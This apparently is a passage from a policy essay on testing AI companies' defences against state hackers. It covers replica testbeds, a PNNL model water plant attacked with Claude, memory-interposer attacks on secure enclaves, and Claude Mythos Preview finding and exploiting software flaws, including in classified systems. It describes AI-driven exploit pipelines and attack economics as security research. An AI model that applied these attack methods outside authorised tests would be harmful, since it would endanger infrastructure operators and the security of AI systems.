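The tests did not prevent Stuxnet's escape. Officials told the *Times* that a coding error had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer, which the engineer later connected to the internet. Tests on borrowed centrifuges were unlikely to reveal this problem, because it depended on what the engineer did with the computer after leaving the plant.

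### Aurora and the National Cyber Range

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy site, connected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to the laboratory's own power grid and attacked it. They sent commands that repeatedly opened and closed a circuit breaker, reconnecting the generator out of step with the grid. Each reconnection jolted the machine, and within minutes it was shaking, smoking and ruined. The Aurora test showed that commands alone could destroy heavy equipment, and nobody could responsibly have run it at a working power station.

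The Pentagon's National Cyber Range in Orlando, Florida, is closer to what an AI test would need. DARPA started the project in 2008, and the Pentagon's testing organisation took it over in 2012. Staff build temporary copies of military networks, run tests at different levels of classification side by side, and wipe the machines afterwards so that no malicious code survives into the next test. The range is good evidence that suitable facilities exist, but the Pentagon publishes few results, so it is hard to tell which tools agencies have used there.

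### A model water plant attacked with Claude

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs working scale models of a water treatment plant, a dam, a freight rail yard and other infrastructure for the US civilian cybersecurity agency. PNNL's *Water Treatment System Platform* describes a model with real pumps, valves and controllers, in which tanks of air stand in for ozone treatment and LEDs for ultraviolet lamps. These substitutes don't affect tests of whether an attacker can take over the controllers.

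In the summer of 2025, PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack this model, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. They had built a system called ALOHA, which takes a written description of an attack and works out the commands to reproduce it. Preparing for an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, rather than the weeks the researchers would have expected (PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026)). When a tool supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method.

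The three-hour figure comes from the system's developers and measures how quickly the system can rebuild an attack, not how likely the attack is to succeed at a real plant. Speed is still useful on a replica because defenders can change something and immediately face the same attack again. An agency that wanted to do this with secret exploits would have to run the AI model inside its classified network. Otherwise, the agency's instructions to the model would pass through an AI company's computers, possibly those of the company being tested.

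### What university researchers found in secure enclaves

Public research on secure enclaves gives an idea of what a laboratory might discover. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even someone who controls the operating system can't read it. (The draft standard's "weight enclaves" are something different.) The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is genuine and is running the expected code. Companies use such enclaves to train proprietary AI models, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*.

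In 2025, researchers defeated these protections with devices that fit between a memory module and its slot. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium built one for less than 50 euros. The team's attack, Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the newer DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and Seto's team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

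The TEE.fail attack exploits how server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who records enough of these results can build a dictionary and look up secret values. The researchers used this to extract an Intel key for signing attestations, which let them make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They also passed an Nvidia check with an attestation from a different computer while running the actual work unprotected.

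RAND allots $1,000 to an amateur's operation, but an amateur would struggle to get into the data centre. The attack itself takes only about three minutes, but the attacker has to open the server and control the core of its operating system, according to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A bribed technician could do the physical part. The main obstacles are therefore the guards, the staff and the software, and a company that assumed the attack needed $170,000 worth of equipment would have been wrong about what kept it safe.

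The case also shows that a laboratory has to copy more than the part it is testing. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the main processor's secure enclave to isolate their memory (Thiergart and colleagues). A laboratory that tested only the accelerator could pass it and miss the weakness in the main processor.

The chipmakers did not treat the attacks as flaws they had to repair. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this type were out of scope, and AMD took the same position. Battering RAM's discoverers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix it, and Intel indicated to the TEE.fail team that it could not update the memory encryption in current processors. Some users have instead begun checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre before sending it secrets. The chipmakers' position is reasonable if the data centre's owner keeps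 strangers and dishonest staff away from the servers, but a company preparing for an attack by an elite state can't assume that.

University teams found all this with little money and no secret tools. A state laboratory with more specialists and better equipment would probably find more, though outsiders can't tell how much more. It might begin with the published attacks, because many companies have not checked whether they are vulnerable to them.

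### Has anyone built the testbeds that Nevo asked for?

Nevo called in 2025 for permanent testbeds where specialists could try to break into AI hardware and study its stray signals. Either the civilian cybersecurity agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works with AI companies, would run them. Nevo also wanted the Defense or Energy Department to build small, highly secure data centres that could run models but not train them, and also be used to test each part of SL5. Neither proposed host for the hardware testbeds is a spy agency with its own secret exploits, so an NSA or Cyber Command team would have to bring the tools.

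No programme announced in 2026 appears to do this. The nearest ones either study AI data centres on paper or test something else:

- NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft in July that analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security (NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026)). The agenda for its workshop that month, issued by NIST (2026), listed talks on SL5 and on a CAISI framework for data-centre security standards, with opening remarks by an official from the Director of National Intelligence's office.
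- The Energy Department's new Stormbreaker testbed evaluates AI models and agents for use in power systems, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).
- A presidential order in June told the NSA to develop classified tests of how well commercial models can hack (SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026)). Like the tests of Mythos on classified systems, these concern the models' abilities.

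The government has much of the necessary equipment and some of the experience. Seven national laboratories have AI testbeds, which vary in their accelerators, connections and security levels, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. A Pentagon project called GUARD has been adding protection against side-channel attacks to commercial Nvidia chips, mainly for computers used in the field (Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025)). There may also be an unannounced classified programme.

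### What a replica can measure

A replica is best for answering narrow questions about equipment. Testers can use one to find out whether a secret exploit can get past a particular version of the encryption device, how long that takes, and what it costs. They can also check whether the limit on outgoing data still holds if the attacker already controls the server.

Repetition makes estimates of a success rate much more precise. In the white-card example, four successes in ten attempts left a range of 12% to 74% for the true rate. Testers could make a hundred attempts on a replica with little added risk to the tool, and 40 successes would narrow the range to about 30% to 50%.

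These results would also make white cards more credible. If laboratory staff have watched the exploit get through the same model of firewall that the company uses, the referee doesn't have to rely on the agency's word that it works.

### What the laboratory can't copy

The company's list of settings describes the network as its engineers believe it to be. An attacker might get in through a test server that somebody forgot to switch off, or a firewall rule that was meant to last a week. Nobody would put these on the list, so the laboratory's replica would lack them. Automatic scans could find some of the differences, but AI companies change their systems constantly, and a replica that was accurate in January may be out of date by June.

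A replica also lacks the company's staff, so it can show whether an attack sets off an alarm but not whether a tired analyst would have ignored it. The alarms may also behave differently, because a laboratory has to disconnect security products from their makers' servers to protect its tools. Some attacks would then seem harder to detect on the replica than they would be at the company.

Testing a replica could reveal a design flaw that every chip shares, but finding chips that have been tampered with requires inspecting the company's own equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign service has altered 10 of the 10,000 accelerator chips in a company's data centre. If the laboratory borrows 100 of them at random, it has only about a 10% chance of getting even one altered chip. If it orders new ones from the factory, its chance is probably close to zero.

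### Passing on the fix without the attack

The laboratory's work helps the company only if the laboratory can recommend a repair. How much the recommendation reveals depends on how specific it is, as these invented examples show.

| What the laboratory recommends | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Lock the servers in cages and put cameras on them | Nothing new, because public attacks are reason enough |
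| Use two encryption devices from different makers in series | Nothing new, because the draft SL5 standard requires it |
| Replace one maker's encryption device | The agency may know of a flaw in it |
| Turn off one feature of one product | Roughly where the flaw is |
| Install a special update from the vendor | Exactly where the flaw is, after comparing versions |

An agency could cite published research to recommend a defense without revealing its own attack. If it had a better secret attack on server memory, for example, it could point to TEE.fail and recommend guarding the memory slots, which would help against both attacks. It would lose little by doing so, since its foreign targets can read the same research and the chipmakers can't patch existing processors.

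Engineers who don't know the reason for a change may make it badly, but the laboratory could check the result by making the same change on the replica and repeating the attack.

After the Aurora test, secrecy left many engineers without the details they needed to prevent similar damage. Electricity companies received a warning in 2007 but no more detailed alert until 2010, long after CNN had broadcast a video of the smoking generator. In 2014 the Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released more than 800 pages about the test to someone who had asked about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

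The agency may also prefer to keep its findings secret. If its hackers find a new flaw in a popular encryption device while attacking the replica, the same attack could work against foreign ministries. The government would normally review whether to tell the vendor, and the company that supplied the plans might never hear about the flaw. Before handing over its plans, a company could reasonably insist that the laboratory recommend some protection against every successful attack, even if it never explains why.

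Two cases from cryptography suggest how long a defense can be in public use before outsiders discover the attack it blocks. In 1995 the NSA had one small operation added to the Secure Hash Algorithm, a government standard for detecting changes to data. It said the change corrected a flaw but did not explain the flaw. Anyone could compare the two versions, and three years later two French researchers published an attack that worked on the original but not on the revision. DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s, was designed from the start to resist another secret attack. Outside researchers had no correction to study, and they did not publish that attack until about 1990.

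A laboratory that found a weakness in an AI accelerator could likewise ask the maker to fix it in the next generation, and outsiders would see little sign of this. Thiergart and colleagues stress that chipmakers need to know about security requirements before they finish a design. The AI company would have to wait years for the new chips and rely on its locks, guards and cameras until then.

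## Has AI made secret exploits less worth protecting?

White cards, retired exploits and replicas all let an agency avoid exposing an exploit that it could not easily replace. In 2026, AI models began finding thousands of software flaws, which may make secret exploits less worth protecting. If a model will probably find an agency's secret flaw next year anyway, the agency loses less by using it in a test this year. Testers might also find a new flaw for each test instead of using one from the agency's stock.

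The online forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* made a version of the first argument soon after Anthropic announced the model that prompted the worry. The post, whose author admits to having little background in cybersecurity, suggested that holders of zero-days might not have long left to use them. It was about attacks on real victims, and it gave several reasons to doubt that holders would rush to attack. The model might not find the kind of flaws that agencies value most. Waiting for the right target might still be worthwhile, even at some risk of losing the exploit. And agencies that expect to have powerful AI tools of their own may see their current stock as less valuable and feel no hurry to use it. That last reason also makes a test more likely, because an agency that places less value on an exploit has less reason to refuse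 the testers.

### What Mythos found and what it cost

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. For commercial programs without public source code, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program.

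Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and browser. Some of its finds had gone unnoticed for decades.

| Software | What the model produced | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings |
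| FFmpeg, a video tool | A 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit, and several others | About $10,000 for several hundred runs |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A 17-year-old flaw, with an exploit that gives full control of some servers over the internet | Several hours |
| Linux | An exploit for a known, repaired flaw, which gives an ordinary user full control | Under $1,000 and half a day |

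Tierney and colleagues roughly estimate the price of a single exploit at $0.6 million to $1.9 million. That is far higher than Anthropic's costs, but the figures are hard to compare because the OpenBSD flaw only crashes a machine, and Anthropic's costs appear to cover running the model but not paying the specialists who check its work. A fall in the prices brokers pay would be better evidence that exploits have lost value, but no such figures seem to be public yet.

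The ages of the flaws may matter more than the costs. The 2017 RAND study found an average life of about seven years, but people did nearly all the searching then. A flaw that had survived for 17 years used to look safe from discovery, but the FreeBSD case shows that its age is no longer a good reason to expect it to survive another year.

The models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times (Carlini and colleagues). By June, Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and a limited version called Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

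Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. More than 100 security experts and executives told the Trump administration in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". If they are right, an agency has more reason to use its exploits, since its rivals could find the same flaws without access to Mythos.

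### Fixing takes longer than finding

An exploit keeps working until someone repairs the flaw it uses, and repairs to open-source software have been slow. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and it knew of 75 repairs. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

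Flaws of all severities show the same pattern. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 22 May count of 1,596 reports and 97 repairs. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs, or 0.8% of all findings. Fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer.

Anthropic had explained the low number in May partly by pointing out that maintainers normally get 90 days, but that explanation was much weaker by September. Anthropic also said it was probably missing some repairs that maintainers had made without announcing them. Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and criticised the company for withholding details.

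Large vendors have fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Browsers and firewalls are among the products that state hackers most want to break into, so exploits for them have probably lost more value than the open-source figures suggest. But a flaw in a neglected library could remain unfixed for years, even if several people have found it with their models.

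### How much less would an agency lose?

When a test exposes an exploit, the agency loses access until a replacement arrives or until the exploit would have stopped working anyway, whichever comes first. If both happen at constant average rates, the expected loss is:

yearly value of the exploit / (yearly rate of natural loss + yearly rate of replacement)

The table applies this formula to an exploit that brings in intelligence worth $20 million a year, an invented figure. The calculation leaves out the cost of making the replacement.

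| How long the exploit would otherwise last, on average | Replacement takes a year | Replacement takes a month | No replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years | $17.5 million | $1.6 million | $140 million |
| One year | $10 million | $1.5 million | $20 million |

When an agency can replace an exploit, faster replacement reduces the loss from using it up much more than faster discovery by outsiders does. If the exploit would have lasted seven years, cutting the wait for a replacement from a year to a month reduces the loss by about 90%. Cutting the exploit's life from seven years to one, with the same year-long wait, reduces the loss by less than half. An agency with its own AI tools may therefore feel freer to use an exploit even if no vendor is close to finding the flaw.

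Faster discovery matters most for the exploit that nobody can replace. But $20 million is still a large loss for one test, so the agency would have to be fairly sure that outsiders were about to find the flaw before it used the exploit.

### Flaws found for the test

Testers could avoid the agency's stock of exploits by using a model to find flaws in the products the AI company uses, building a new exploit from what it finds, and reporting the flaw to the vendor after the test. Nobody would have used the exploit before, so an investigator could not use the company's logs to trace it to an old operation in a foreign ministry. When the vendor fixed the flaw, the agency would not lose anything it had been relying on. This largely removes the conflict between quick repairs and secrecy in Nevo's proposal.

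The agency would have to commit to reporting every flaw it found this way. Otherwise its hackers might keep the best ones for foreign operations and give the testers the rest.

Testers could also prove when they had the exploit. Carlini and colleagues publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but it will match the report when they release it after the repair. A test team could give the company such a fingerprint on the first day. This doesn't help an agency that wants to keep its exploit secret, because nobody can check the fingerprint until the agency reveals the exploit.

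Using a new flaw still exposes other people for a while. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to repair. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues describe the repair as a roadmap to the bug. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Testers, too, can now get exploits for known flaws cheaply, without asking an agency to search its archive.

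If government testers attacked Anthropic with help from its ordinary online service, the company could read their plans. Running Mythos on classified networks would avoid this problem, and the NSA is authorised to do so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Anthropic could just as well run the model against its own network, without an agency's permission or help.

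### Mythos and the classified systems

American intelligence agencies have already tried something like this on themselves. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek published. The official said that Anthropic and the agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, though this did not mean it had been able to exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

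Both accounts could be true if the model found the flaws quickly and exploited them later. But Warner was repeating a secondhand description while arguing for mandatory testing of AI models, and the official was a single anonymous source with an obvious reason to calm people down. The safest conclusion is that the model quickly found real weaknesses in systems the government tries hard to protect.

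It is also unclear what the model attacked. The Next Web describes agencies testing their own classified "environments", with no intrusion from outside. Neither account mentions or rules out a replica. Success on a working network would reveal more about how well the agencies manage their systems than success on a copy would. The meaning of the result also depends on where the model started. Classified networks generally have no connection to the internet, so the testers presumably put the model inside or gave it software to examine, much as in an assumed-breach test.

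The most useful detail for an AI company is that the agencies used a commercial model that dozens of organisations already had. The only secrets were the flaws it found, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agencies used a stored exploit to find them. A similar test on an AI company would produce a list of weaknesses that needed careful protection, but the agency would not have to protect the tool.

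### Which secret exploits would keep their value?

An attacker who finds a flaw often still has to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defence kept it from producing a working remote exploit in several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not build a working exploit for that either. An agency that holds a reliable remote exploit for Linux may therefore have something the model could not yet make.

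The model did better with browsers. Carlini and colleagues worked with it to build a web page that gave an attacker control of the operating system's core when somebody visited. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to combine pieces into complete attack chains. So the difficulty of building a chain protects some secret exploits for now, but relying on that difficulty for long would be unwise.

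An agency can test whether AI would find a particular exploit by running a model on the same software inside a classified network. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, the chance of finding it is about 63% after 1,000 runs and nearly 100% after 10,000. In the OpenBSD search, 1,000 runs cost under $20,000. If the flaw turns up early, the agency loses little by giving the exploit to the testers. If 1,000 runs find nothing, a vendor with a bigger budget or a better model might still find it.

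The exploits that survive such searches could become more valuable. Imagine an agency with 40 exploits, of which AI tools have an 80% chance of finding each of 20 within a year, and a 10% chance of finding each of the others. It would expect to lose 18 in the first year and keep 22, including 18 of the hard-to-find ones. The expected loss rate would then fall from 45% in the first year to about 23% in the second. With a smaller stock that was safer on average, the agency would have good reason to hold back what was left. It would do best to use the exploits that AI can find early, before everyone has finished searching.

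Former officials expect arguments about this inside government. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, predicted "a real equity conversation" in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. Adamski reasoned that if the United States exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, it must also defend its own infrastructure against that flaw. This has always been an argument for disclosure, and it is stronger when the adversary can search with AI too. Another person familiar with several agencies' thinking said they wanted both to secure code and to use AI to find flaws in networks. Agencies could do both by reporting the flaws that models find easily and keeping the others, which would again leave testers with the less valuable exploits.

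### Secrecy over encryption

Late in 2026 the government wanted more secrecy about another kind of AI discovery. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

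The government helped decide what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week in which the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while the government said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

Journalists then reported that the NSA had also tried to restrict the research. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause it, partly because it feared Chinese theft. In a Reuters report published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and first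 access to any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz). The agency denied the general charge, but DiMolfetta noted that it did not say whether it had asked for the pauses.

Encryption weaknesses take longer to repair than the flaws from Project Glasswing, which helps explain why a government would treat them more cautiously. Vendors can fix a browser in days or weeks, but Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing to replace the encryption in their own systems by the middle of 2027, and had originally expected to take several years. The NSA (2026) warned that some devices might need new hardware and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. No upgrade can protect what they have already copied. A method of breaking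 encryption would therefore stay valuable long after the public learned that it existed. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of an exploit for equipment that its owners rarely update.

Critics doubt that secrecy will last long enough to help. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy might allow a few months for upgrades, but American companies would also be doing less to find the next weakness during that time.

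The episode could make it more important for attack tests to find holes in AI companies' defences, because the companies now hold discoveries that a foreign intelligence service would badly want, even apart from the model weights. If the companies also had to employ more people with clearances, an agency could trust more of their staff with the details of a test. But the reported proposal concerns cryptographers, and the staff who would see a secret exploit are mostly security engineers.

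### What has become cheaper to spend?

Of the four capabilities that agencies would put at risk in a test, only zero-day exploits have clearly become less worth protecting, and only some of those have. This is a judgement based on the evidence above, because agencies do not publish how much they value their tools.

| Capability | What AI has changed | Cheaper to spend? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits | Outsiders find flaws sooner, and agencies can replace them faster | Yes, if a model can find the flaw; probably not if models keep missing it |
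| Implants | Programmers can write new ones faster, but defenders can analyse captured ones faster too | Only if written for the test |
| Close access | Some device flaws are easier to find | Mostly no |
| Recruitment | Very little | No |

Implants could even become riskier to expose. Mythos Preview can reconstruct a commercial program's code, and the same skill would help a defender understand a captured implant. That gives an agency more reason to write a separate implant for the test.

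Mythos Preview also found flaws that gave Anthropic's researchers full control of smartphones, so some attacks on a device that an officer can hold may become easier. But a close-access operation also requires getting an officer into the building, which a model that finds software flaws can't do.
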